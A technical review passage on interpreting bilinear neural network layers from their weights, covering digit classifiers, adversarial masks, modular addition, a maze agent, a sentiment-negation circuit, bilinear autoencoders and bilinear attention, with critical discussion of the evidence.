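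How readable the pictures are depends partly on how the network was trained. The decomposition is equally exact without regularisation, and it can usefully reveal overfitting. But if someone else trained the network for accuracy alone, the decomposition may contain many patterns that come from overfitting. On MNIST, the regularisation that cleans up the pictures does not reduce accuracy, though it may on harder tasks.

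### Recovering a hidden rule

The strokes and edges look plausible, but nobody knows in advance which eigenvectors a digit classifier should have. A task with a known rule allows a stricter test. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged interpretability researchers to work out how he had labelled a classifier's training images. His rule compared each image with a hidden target, a particular handwritten 1. He labelled an image "true" if it was similar enough to the target or to its negative (the target with light and dark exchanged), and "false" otherwise.

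Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the original challenge. According to Pearce and colleagues, that solution combined several methods and required the data set and a hint about what to look for.

Pearce and colleagues' method does not work on the architecture of Casper's network, so they trained their own bilinear network on the same task. They then decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue showed the target and was sufficient for the task on its own. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues sharpened the decision on the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

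This rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well. Let t be the target, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let m = t − ½ be the same image with ½ subtracted from every pixel. The target and its negative then differ from uniform grey by m and −m, so

(m·(x − ½))²

has the same large value for both. This is one squared dot product with a bias, exactly the form of a single eigenvector term. (Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the images, which a quadratic can't do.) The network therefore needed biases for this constant as well as for its threshold.

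The experiment shows that if a bilinear layer has learned a simple quadratic rule, its eigenvectors reveal it. It doesn't show that the method is better than the one that solved the original challenge, because the two were applied to different networks. In a harder test, researchers would look for a rule that they did not know beforehand and that needs several eigenvectors, such as similarity to any of three targets.

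### Adversarial masks

If the eigenvectors describe what the network responds to, we should be able to use them to design patterns that make the network misclassify images when added to them. Pearce and colleagues constructed such patterns, called adversarial masks, directly from the weights.

Adding the eigenvector's own picture to an image can also change the image's dot products with other eigenvectors' pictures, because the pictures overlap. Eigenvectors for different digits need not be orthogonal, and even those for the same digit can stop being orthogonal when E converts them to pixels. For example, if two pictures are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adding the first to an image increases its dot product with the first by 1 and with the second by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead still increases the first dot product by 1 but doesn't change the second, since 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

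The pseudoinverse of a matrix of eigenvectors gives a mask for each eigenvector that affects it and leaves the others in the matrix unchanged. Pearce and colleagues used the top ten positive eigenvectors, and the resulting masks for the digit 3 do not look like a 3.

One experiment tested the masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 on a network trained with input noise. As a control, the pixels of each mask were shuffled, which keeps their values but destroys the pattern. The real masks lowered accuracy much more than the shuffled ones, and the network more often mistook other digits for a 3. A second experiment, on a network trained without regularisation, applied the mask only to border pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. This exploited the overfitting visible in the eigenvectors.

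Constructing a mask requires no training and no forward passes (running the network on an input), although choosing the border pixels does require the data set. The algebra also predicts the effect. If a mask raises the dot product v·x by α, the eigenvector's contribution to the score changes by

λ(2α(v·x) + α²).

For a positive eigenvalue, this is positive for every image if α is large enough. A strong mask was therefore certain to raise this part of the score for 3. The experiment was needed to find out whether moderate masks raise it enough to change the classification, since they also affect the contributions of all the eigenvectors outside the chosen ten.

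Shuffled pixels are a weak control for judging how well the attack works. Pearce and colleagues do not compare their masks with standard attacks, which use the network's gradients to search for a damaging pattern. The advantage they show is that a person can see the weakness in the weights and design the attack by hand.

### How much MNIST can tell us

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* describes MNIST as solvable with linear models, unlike SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. A single bilinear layer of width 128 with 256 hidden units, trained on about 73,000 greyscale SVHN images, reached a validation accuracy of 83% to 85%. The study uses that layer's weights to compare stages of training, but doesn't examine whether its eigenvectors are as readable as those for MNIST.

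Ordinary layers may also be easy to interpret on MNIST. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives a formula for the quadratic function that best approximates a trained MLP, assuming normally distributed inputs. It finds that this approximation is often enough to interpret networks trained on simple image data such as MNIST. If so, ordinary layers can provide much of the benefit of bilinear layers on this data set without being replaced, although their quadratic form is approximate and a bilinear layer's is exact. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) also found that a gated layer that keeps a nonlinearity had eigenvectors similar to those of a bilinear layer.

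The classifiers also avoid the main difficulties of interpreting larger models. They have ten outputs with known meanings, so ten eigenvectors per output make only a hundred pictures, few enough for a person to look at them all. A layer in the middle of a deep network may have thousands of unlabeled output directions, and its inputs are activations that we can't view as images. The MNIST results therefore support the claim that people can understand the parts of a bilinear layer, but only where the inputs and outputs are already understandable.

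### Modular addition

Modular addition, a common test task in interpretability, is another case where we know what the solution should look like. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Each number enters as a list of p entries, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. Since the input contains only two 1s, the interaction matrix for an output c is almost a table of answers. The matrix is symmetric, so the pair a and b contributes twice its entry to the score for c.

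Networks usually fill in this table with waves. With ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the function cos(ω(a + b − c)) is largest when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so adding up a few such waves singles out the right answer. A standard identity turns the wave into products:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb − ωc) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb − ωc).

Each product combines a function of a with a function of b, which is what a bilinear hidden unit computes. A ReLU layer cannot compute these products directly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that earlier analyses of ReLU networks found the waves but treated the MLP layer as a black box. The paper proposes that the layer performs a kind of numerical integration.

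Eigenvectors should work well here too. For a single wave, the interaction matrix has four nonzero eigenvalues, p/4 twice and −p/4 twice. Equal eigenvalues leave the choice of eigenvectors partly arbitrary, but in this case every choice is a wave with the same frequency, so the ambiguity does no harm. (This is a calculation for an ideal solution, not a measurement on a trained network.)

Trained bilinear networks learn the waves. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* trains a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The network fitted the training pairs almost at once, and much later its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from chance to perfect. Even after that, its set of frequencies kept changing until near the end of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a related network with squared units and p = 20 that receives each number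 as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves. This network learned the waves one after another, starting with the strongest.

The weights can still be hard to read. A forum post, *expanding the scope of superposition*, describes a small bilinear network for modular addition that used two frequencies. The network had enough room to store them separately, but mixed them in all four columns of its embedding. Nearly all the weights of the bilinear layer were close to 1 or −1, with no visible structure. Multiplying the embedding and the bilinear weights by a suitable matrix made many weights zero and the rest easy to interpret, without changing the network's function.

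The post suggests that mixing lets a network produce larger outputs while keeping its individual weights small, which lowers the loss. This differs from the superposition discussed earlier, which results from a shortage of dimensions. The post uses an unmixing matrix built by hand with prior knowledge of the solution, a step that eigenvectors could make unnecessary. If the mixing matrix is orthogonal, mixing changes neither the eigenvalues nor the eigenvectors when they are expressed in terms of the original inputs.

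Modular addition is a good test of whether a method finds a known algorithm. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* compares bilinear layers with other kinds on addition modulo 97, measuring how strongly the table for each output concentrates on a few frequencies. For the bilinear networks, the table follows from the weights. For the others, the researchers get it by running the network on all 9,409 input pairs. Most tasks have far too many inputs for this, so modular addition is a poor test of whether we need to read the weights.

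### A maze-playing agent

The most ambitious of these applications is a network that chooses actions instead of classifying inputs. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train agents to play simple video games with randomly generated levels. They replaced the ReLU layers in a simplified version of IMPALA, an existing network design, with bilinear ones. On the easy versions of four games, the bilinear agent performed as well as the ReLU agent, and sometimes better.

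Most of the layers are convolutions, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. A bilinear convolution applies two filters to each patch of the image and multiplies the results, so its interaction matrix describes how pairs of values within a patch interact. Oozeer and colleagues call the matrix's eigenvectors eigenfilters.

In one game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The agent's inner layers have no output labelled "cheese", so the researchers studied how it detects the cheese by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. They trained it on 2,000 mazes with cheese at a particular position and 2,000 without cheese. They then split the probe's weights into components and used the strongest, which accounted for 30% of the variance, as the output direction for a bilinear convolution. It took 16 components to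 account for 90% of the variance.

The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also to other parts of the maze. The top negative one cancelled much of the response to those other parts without erasing the response to the cheese. Together they form a rough cheese detector. But the bilinear convolutions may contribute little to detecting the cheese. On a measure that counts both missed and false detections, probes on the output of whole blocks scored almost 100%, while probes on the output of the bilinear convolutions inside those blocks scored between 0% and 69%. Each block also passes its input along unchanged, and this route seems to carry most of the information.

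To test which eigenvectors matter, the researchers removed some and let the agent play 20 mazes. In the last fully connected layer, keeping one eigenvector per action was enough for a success rate near 100%, even though many other eigenvalues were large. This is good evidence that a few eigenvectors can account for an agent's behaviour in these mazes.

The results for the convolutions are weaker evidence than they appear. Keeping two eigenfilters per output channel fully restored performance, but this removes nothing, because these layers have no output matrix P and each channel is therefore a single hidden unit with at most two nonzero eigenvalues. With one eigenfilter per channel in every convolution, the paper says that the agent fails, then says in the next sentence that it succeeds after some wrong moves. The agent could also solve mazes, though more slowly, with the entire last convolution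 removed. None of these tests specifically removed the cheese detector's eigenfilters, so they don't establish that the agent relies on that detector.

Oozeer and colleagues report "significant challenges" in interpreting the eigenfilters without data. Looking at the examples that most strongly activated an eigenvector usually didn't help either. They made progress by starting from the probe's output direction. Finding that direction required 4,000 labelled mazes, whereas the digit classifiers already have output directions.

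## What the decomposition shows in language models

An MLP layer inside a language model has no named outputs like the ten classes of a digit classifier. Later layers can read what it writes along any direction, so we can't tell from its weights alone which output directions to explain. In a shallow model we can use the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. That was enough for the quotation-mark example in the one-layer transformer. In a deeper model we could decompose the last layer first, then use the directions it reads as the outputs to explain in the layer before it. Pearce and colleagues mention this option, but they instead train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output and explain the autoencoder's features.

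The method therefore uses data only to choose features. Once we have chosen a feature, we can work out from the weights how the layer computes it for every possible input. But if a behaviour never occurs in the autoencoder's training text, the dictionary will probably have no direction for it, and nobody will look at its interaction matrix. A backdoor could be such a behaviour, so the safety argument for reading weights is weaker for language models than for classifiers.

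### A circuit that reverses sentiment

The most detailed example is a circuit (a small part of a network that does one recognisable job) in a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues trained the model on about 2 billion tokens from a cleaned-up version of TinyStories, and trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers.

Two output features of layer 4, called the not-good and not-bad features, activate on negations such as "not". The not-good feature makes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the not-bad feature does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975, so the autoencoder uses two features to represent what is almost a single axis.

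To see how the layer computes the not-good feature, the researchers rewrote the feature's interaction matrix in terms of input features. The fifteen strongest interactions resemble an AND gate. Input features for negation words interact strongly with input features that make negative words more likely, while neither kind interacts much with itself. One input feature that favours positive words interacts with the opposite sign. All fifteen interactions are far larger than the typical one, which has a size of about 0.004.

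Suppose, for example, that a story has described an unpleasant dog, and the vector at the current token already favours words like "mean". If the current token is "not", both kinds of input feature are present, and the layer shifts the prediction towards "nice". (A later sentence in the paper describes the same group of input features as positive. That looks like a slip, since the circuit would then strengthen the sentiment instead of reversing it.)

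The eigenvalues are consistent with this reading. Two stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, and a product of two nearly orthogonal directions gives two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign. A single hidden unit with these two eigenvalues would multiply two directions about 92° apart.

To see how the pair works in an idealised case, let p and q be the eigenvectors with the positive and negative eigenvalue, and suppose that negation lies exactly along (p + q)/√2 and negative sentiment along (p − q)/√2. Positive sentiment then points in the opposite direction to negative sentiment, along (q − p)/√2.

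| Active input features, each with strength 1 | 0.62(p·x)² | −0.66(q·x)² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment only | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation and negative sentiment | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation and positive sentiment | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

Either feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When negation and negative sentiment occur together, the two features add along p and cancel along q. The real features lie only partly along these eigenvectors, but Pearce and colleagues found the same arrangement when they plotted them. The sentiment features lined up with the difference between the unembedding directions for "bad" and "good", and the negation features lined up with the layer's input for the text "not" alone. Neither direction comes from the autoencoder, which makes this a useful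 check.

The pair also stands out more clearly than we would expect from the random construction discussed earlier, where the eigenvalues of an AND were hardly larger than those produced by interference. If 0.004 is also the typical size of the entries of this 512 × 512 matrix, then a random matrix of the same kind has eigenvalues between about −0.18 and 0.18. But the same rough estimate implies that the two eigenvectors account for only about a fifth of the matrix's sum of squared entries.

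These two eigenvectors only partly predict the not-good feature's activation. The value computed from them has a correlation of 0.66 with the activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively. The other 510 eigenvectors account for the rest, and nobody has described what they do.

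Pearce and colleagues say that they "cherry-pick" this circuit. It is also close to the most favourable case for a bilinear layer, because reversing sentiment means multiplying a quantity that can be positive or negative by another quantity, and one hidden unit can do that. The evidence is correlational, as the researchers do not report removing the two eigenvectors to see whether the model then completes "not" differently. The account also covers only one layer. It does not explain how the sentiment features arise at the position of "not", although attention must have brought at least some of that information from earlier words.

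### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

A hand-picked circuit doesn't show how common such circuits are, so the researchers also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate output features in general. They used three bilinear transformers: the TinyStories model, a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters, and a 16-layer model with 335 million. The two larger models were trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. In each model, they trained an autoencoder on the output of a layer about two thirds of the way up, then compared each feature's activation with the value computed from its top few eigenvectors alone.

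The average correlation was around 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. Plots for nine randomly chosen features of the largest model show that the approximation usually follows large activations well, and that low correlations mostly occur in features that never become very active. Encouragingly, results were broadly similar across the three models, whose sizes span a tenfold range.

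As before, squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is 42% for a correlation of 0.65 and 56% for 0.75. Two eigenvectors out of 512 or more therefore explain much of the variance, but they only approximate the computation. The exact decomposition that distinguishes bilinear layers requires the full set of eigenvectors.

The correlations also cover only inputs on which the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues defend this by saying that "noise" dominates the inactive cases, and the restriction makes sense if we want to know what causes large activations. But in the small model, 30 of 2,048 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens. The correlations ignore the other 98.5%, so they don't test whether an approximation captures what keeps the feature off. In the idealised negation circuit, the positive eigenvector alone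 gives the correct value of 1.24 when negation and negative sentiment occur together, but it also gives 0.31 for every "not" without sentiment, where the true value is about zero. An approximation can make this error on thousands of tokens without lowering its correlation.

Two comparisons would make the numbers easier to interpret. One is the same measurement for random output directions. If a layer's inputs vary mainly along a few directions, even a meaningless output might correlate quite well with one or two eigenvectors. The other is how often people can make sense of the eigenvectors of randomly chosen features, which the researchers don't report. A feature can depend on just two eigenvectors that nobody understands. People can read one circuit, but it isn't clear how many of the thousands of features with measured correlations are similarly readable.

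### The effect of training the autoencoder for longer

The correlations depend heavily on how long the autoencoders are trained, which is not a property of the language model. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training length | Mean correlation | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
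|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

"Loss recovered" measures how much of the layer's contribution to prediction remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real output. The first and last autoencoders are nearly equally good by this measure and by squared error, but the mean correlation more than triples from the first to the last.

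The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, and only the set of output directions changed. Low rank therefore depends on both the layer and the output direction, and two dictionaries that reconstruct the output about equally well can contain directions of very different rank.

One plausible explanation is that a briefly trained encoder direction is the sum of a good direction and a small error. The error then adds a part to the interaction matrix with many unrelated interactions that two eigenvectors can't capture. The distribution of correlations fits this explanation fairly well. In autoencoders with little training, the features fall into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low, and further training moves features into the high group. Pearce and colleagues call this a "hidden" transition near convergence. The effect doesn't seem to come from rare features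 having fewer training examples, because how often a feature is active has little to do with how well the eigenvectors approximate it.

If this explanation is right, researchers could use the correlation to decide when to stop training an autoencoder, which they can't do with reconstruction error. A dictionary whose features are still getting simpler to compute has not converged, even if its error has stopped falling. Using the correlation as a training target would be riskier, since it would reward directions that are easy to compute whether or not later layers use them.

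It also makes the results for the three models harder to compare with other results. A lower correlation in a future, larger model might mean that its features need more eigenvectors, or only that its autoencoder needed more training. Even among the published results, the longest-trained autoencoder in this experiment reaches a correlation of 0.59 with two eigenvectors, less than the main results show with one. This may be because its dictionary has sixteen features per dimension instead of four, but the last doubling of training still added 0.07, so the correlation had not leveled off.

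### Quadratic features

In the work described so far, the layer is quadratic but the dictionary is linear, with one direction per feature. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* makes the dictionary quadratic too. The method works on any model's activations, and the experiments use ordinary models, so it describes what a model represents but not how its MLP layers compute it.

In a bilinear autoencoder, each feature has a symmetric matrix Mᵢ, and its strength is zᵢ = xᵀMᵢx. The autoencoder does not try to rebuild x. It rebuilds the table of all products of two entries, xxᵀ, as the sum of the matrices zᵢMᵢ. For activations with 1,024 entries this table has over a million numbers, but training never has to write it out. If ⟨A, B⟩ stands for multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results, then zᵢ = ⟨Mᵢ, xxᵀ⟩, and the squared error of the reconstruction is

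Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Mᵢ, Mⱼ⟩ − 2 Σᵢ zᵢ² + |x|⁴.

It contains only the strengths, the length of x and the overlaps between features. A penalty encourages each feature to concentrate its activity on few tokens. The penalty compares the sum of a feature's absolute strengths with the square root of the sum of their squares, so shrinking all the strengths by the same factor doesn't reduce it.

The paper tests three kinds of feature. "Atomic" features are single squares, (w·x)². "Composite" features are weighted sums of a few squares from a shared pool, and "quadratic" features can be any quadratic function that the pool allows. A feature's eigenvectors and eigenvalues determine its geometry. An atomic feature grows stronger with distance from a plane, on either side. A composite feature with two equal positive eigenvalues is equally strong at every point on a circle, so it can represent a property whose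 values form a ring, while a linear dictionary needs several directions to do so. If the eigenvalues have different signs, the surfaces of equal strength are hyperboloids.

The weights determine the subspace and the shape of these surfaces, but not where in the subspace the activations lie. To find out, the researchers project real tokens onto a feature's top three eigenvectors, and they base most of their interpretations on the resulting plots. In one plot, the word "drug" lies between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. In another, "de" in names like Catherine de' Medici lies between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de". A third feature is positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for".

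Most experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model, and autoencoders with 8,192 features. Training one autoencoder took about 8 million tokens and fifteen minutes on a consumer graphics card. Quadratic features gave the lowest reconstruction error in every layer tested, followed by composite and then atomic features. Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results, though both the bilinear autoencoders and the ordinary one did much worse on Llama. Llama's activations have twice as many entries as Qwen's, and therefore four times as many products, but the dictionaries were no larger.

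After a correction for the different targets, the bilinear autoencoders also had lower errors than an ordinary sparse autoencoder in most layers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ordinary autoencoder could use only 32 features per token, while the bilinear ones were only penalized for dense activity, and about 10% of the features in the published viewer are dense. According to a theorem in the paper, a random input in 1,024 dimensions is about 10⁵⁶ times less likely to exceed a threshold of ½ for an atomic feature than for a linear one. But this gap comes from applying the same threshold to w·x and its square, since (w·x)² > ½ requires |w·x| to exceed about 0.71. With a threshold of ¼ for the square, the atomic feature would respond to the same inputs as the linear one, plus their negatives.

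In the paper, five dimensions capture most composite features well, whereas quadratic features usually need many. The paper concludes that low-rank structure "does not emerge unless explicitly required". Each composite feature can draw on only about 16 squares on average, a strict constraint that partly builds in low rank. The earlier output features of Pearce and colleagues became low-rank without any such constraint, which makes their result more interesting, if it holds up under better controls.

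Individual features were not very stable. When the paper compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the penalty, individual features agreed by only 15% to 50%, even after being matched as well as possible. The spaces covered by whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The overall space is therefore reproducible, but any method that reconstructs the strongest patterns in the same data should find roughly the same space, and people inspect and label the individual features. The paper suggests asking which decomposition is most interpretable instead of which is true. That is reasonable if the goal is a readable description, but less so for claiming that the model itself uses a certain feature, and the paper leaves the causal tests for that to future work.

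Quadratic features could simplify the analysis of a bilinear layer considerably. The output of such a layer in a given direction is xᵀQx = ⟨Q, xxᵀ⟩, which is linear in xxᵀ. If the autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ well, the output is approximately

Σᵢ zᵢ⟨Q, Mᵢ⟩,

with one coefficient per feature and no interactions between features. A dictionary of 8,192 quadratic features would need 8,192 coefficients for each output, compared with about 34 million for the pairs in a linear dictionary of the same size. The difficulty would move into the features, which are harder to label than directions. The published experiments don't test this, because the models they use have ordinary MLP layers, which are not linear in xxᵀ.

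### Two views of models the size of GPT-2

The claim by Pearce and colleagues that weight-based interpretability is viable "even for large language models" rests largely on the negation circuit and the low-rank results. Riggs, who argues for studying bilinear transformers, gave a much less confident report in 2026. He wrote that he could not yet interpret a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), and therefore could not present these models as a safe alternative. He was trying to reverse-engineer a language task and some toy algorithms, and found it very hard despite the architecture's advantages.

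The two statements concern models of similar size, since the 162-million-parameter model of Pearce and colleagues follows the design of GPT-2 small. They don't strictly contradict each other, because many output features of a single layer could have simple approximations even if nobody can yet explain what the whole model does. Riggs's models also have bilinear attention, so he has more to explain. But Riggs's statement is the better guide for a reader who takes "viable" to mean that a developer could now explain a language model from its weights, because he has every reason to want the method to work and reports that so far it doesn't.

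He still thinks bilinear models are the right place to work, arguing that a researcher who can't solve a problem there is at least confused about something easy to analyse. One of his responses was to train a two-layer attention-only model on a simpler, artificial language with known rules. For example, "alice" precedes "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. These frequencies are visible in the weights, and so are rules that link words further apart. For some of the longer-range rules, though, the model multiplies two negative numbers instead of the expected two positive ones. Because he wrote the rules himself, he can check whether a method finds them, much as Casper's hidden target allowed for images.

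Since 2024, nobody seems to have extracted a circuit as detailed as the negation circuit from the MLP weights of a multi-layer language model. Much of the later work has focused on other tools. *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, of which Riggs is a senior author, uses only the weights to compare 101 stages in the training of a two-layer transformer on ordinary text. It detects distinct phases that the usual comparisons fail to separate, but the paper acknowledges that it shows more about detecting changes than about finding the components responsible. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* finds interpretability less developed than any other use of tensors in language models except tokenization.

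## Stacks of bilinear layers and whole bilinear transformers

When bilinear layers are stacked, each layer multiplies the products computed by the layer before it. If one layer computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₃x₄, and the next computes y₁y₂, the result is x₁x₂x₃x₄. Each layer doubles the maximum degree, so L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ, which is 8 for three layers and 4,096 for twelve. Without biases, a plain stack contains only terms of the highest degree. Dooms and colleagues consider this harmful because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms, so they append the constant 1 to each layer's input.

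With three layers, the interaction matrix for an output becomes an array with eight input indices. For an input with 256 entries and a constant, this array has 257⁸ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Merging the entries that multiply the same inputs in a different order still leaves about 500 trillion coefficients. With 256 hidden units per layer, the matrices W, V and P of all three layers have only about 600,000 entries in total.

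### Keeping the tensor in factors

A tensor network is a large tensor written as smaller tensors joined along shared indices. The simplest example is a matrix product AB, where the columns of A and the rows of B share an index. A stack of bilinear layers forms a tree-shaped network. Each layer multiplies two copies of its input, so the original input enters a three-layer stack eight times. The copies of each layer are identical, so we need to store its tensor only once. The size of the full tensor grows exponentially with the number of indices, while the total size of the stored tensors grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

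Some properties of the full tensor are easy to calculate from its factors. For example, we can find the sum of squared entries of AB without calculating AB, by multiplying AᵀA and BBᵀ entry by entry and adding up the results. These two matrices have only as many rows and columns as the dimension that A and B share. Repeating this kind of step through the tree gives the norm of the full tensor, the overlap between two networks' tensors, and the contribution of any direction between two layers to the full tensor.

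For a single layer, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the input of a given length that most increases the output. Finding that input for two layers is NP-hard in general. Isolating the joint effect of several features also takes much more computation as the number of features grows, because inclusion–exclusion requires the output for every combination of them. The three features in the earlier example required 8 outputs, but eight features require 256 and sixteen require 65,536.

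The factors are not unique. If we multiply one layer's output by an invertible matrix U and the next layer's input by U⁻¹, the network computes the same function, but the interaction matrices of both layers change. Because of this gauge freedom, the eigenvectors of a middle layer depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unless something else fixes that choice. We can also use this freedom to choose coordinates that make the network easier to read.

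### A three-layer digit classifier

Dooms and colleagues used this freedom to analyse a network with three bilinear layers. They call the architecture a χ-net, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable network". It has a linear embedding into 256 dimensions, the bilinear layers with biases, and a linear map to ten classes. They trained it on greyscale SVHN house numbers with added Gaussian noise.

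Accuracy rose from 83.8% with one bilinear layer to 85.4% with three and 86.5% with four. ReLU networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points better at every depth, so the abstract's claim of "equal accuracy" is somewhat overstated. A linear model reached only 23%.

One layer's weights alone can't show which of its outputs matter to later layers. A layer might have very large weights for an output that the next layer doesn't use. The ODT algorithm (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation) accounts for later layers.

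1. Starting at the input, it splits each layer's flattened tensor into a part with orthonormal rows and a remainder, and moves the remainder into the next layer. The network's function doesn't change, but all the information about size ends up at the output.
2. Working back from the output, it computes a matrix for each connection between layers that measures how much every direction there contributes to the whole network's tensor. The eigenvectors of this matrix, ordered by eigenvalue, become the new coordinates.
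3. It removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. A theorem bounds the resulting error in the tensor, but not the effect on the loss, which the paper leaves for future work.

All copies of a layer are identical, so each layer needs this treatment only once. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the main obstacle for wide models, since memory use grows with the cube of the width.

The algorithm removed about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The paper also compares the effective number of dimensions ODT finds at each connection with the number from an ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer separately.

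| Connection | SVD of separate layers | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to class scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The last row shows why the later layers matter. Only ten class scores follow layer 3, so at most ten directions in its output can affect them, but an analysis of the layer alone finds 229. The numbers in the first two rows are very small because the constant dominates there. Without the constant, ODT finds about 14 dimensions at every connection.

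In the first two layers, interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Multiplying a feature by a constant is linear, so these layers are nearly linear, and most of the multiplication between features happens in layer 3. This made the network fairly easy to interpret. Dooms and colleagues traced the layer 3 eigenvectors for each digit back to the pixels through the linear parts of the earlier layers. The top positive eigenvector for a digit often looked like a typical example of it, and the second often looked like its most noticeable stroke. A strong negative eigenvector for 5 showed a stroke closing the top part, which would make the digit look like a 9.

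They also examined a 3 that looked almost like a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect was one for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 just enough for the network to classify the image as a 3. Looking only at the few largest eigenvectors would have given the wrong answer.

The experiment shows that decomposing the whole network can find structure that analyzing each layer separately misses. It is weaker evidence about deep computation, because this network behaves much like a single bilinear layer with linear layers before it, and the two extra layers raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Removing every interaction in the first two layers except those with the constant would test directly how much their nonlinearity matters, but the paper doesn't report this test. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions across layers to be harder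 to interpret. ODT's directions at each connection are also orthogonal, so they can have the same trouble with overlapping features as the eigenvectors of a single layer. The group's project page, CompInterp, describes work on extending these methods to convolutional networks and transformers.

### Bilinear attention

Writing a whole transformer as a polynomial also requires replacing softmax in its attention layers. In ordinary attention, a head computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each position it can attend to. It applies softmax to the dot products q·k and uses the results as weights in a sum of the value vectors.

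Bilinear attention computes two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their dot products. The weight that position s gives to position t is

(q₁ₛ·k₁ₜ)(q₂ₛ·k₂ₜ),

and the head's output at s is the sum of these weights times vₜ. Both queries, both keys and the value are linear in the activations, so each term is a product of five activations and the layer has degree 5. A simpler version uses the same queries and keys twice, which squares the dot product. In either version the weights need not add up to 1, and in the version with two sets they can be negative.

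This extends Sharkey's formula for a one-layer transformer, which took the attention weights as given. The tensor now describes how strongly a head attends to a token as well as the effect of attending to it. But the degree rises much faster with depth. An attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP layer has degree 10, and twelve such pairs have degree 10¹².

Bilinear attention can also be cheaper for long texts. The product of two dot products is itself a dot product between longer vectors,

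(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where q₁ ⊗ q₂ lists all products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. If queries, keys and values have d entries, these longer vectors have d². The head can add up the products of (k₁ ⊗ k₂) and v as it moves through the text, and each new query only needs this running total. The cost for n tokens then grows like nd³ instead of n²d. Softmax doesn't allow this rearrangement, because it has to exponentiate each dot product before adding.

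The rearrangement reduces computation when n is larger than d². Riggs gives a threshold of about 1,600 tokens for d = 128 in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, but his formulas imply 128², or 16,384. At a million tokens, the rearrangement would reduce computation by a factor of about 60. These estimates ignore how efficiently each method runs on hardware, and current software gives softmax attention a large advantage there.

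The running total has a fixed size of d³ numbers, about 2.1 million for d = 128, however long the text is. This limits the table of attention weights to rank at most d² before later positions are masked out, whereas softmax can produce a table of full rank. With d = 128, the limit matters only for texts longer than 16,384 tokens. For shorter texts, a more important difference may be how sharply a head can focus. If two positions have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives the first 2.7 times as much weight as the second. If both scores double, the ratio rises to 7.4. Squared attention gives a ratio of 4 in both cases, so a head can't focus more sharply by making its queries longer. In Riggs's experiments, bilinear attention nevertheless needed only a little extra training data.

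### Residual connections and normalisation

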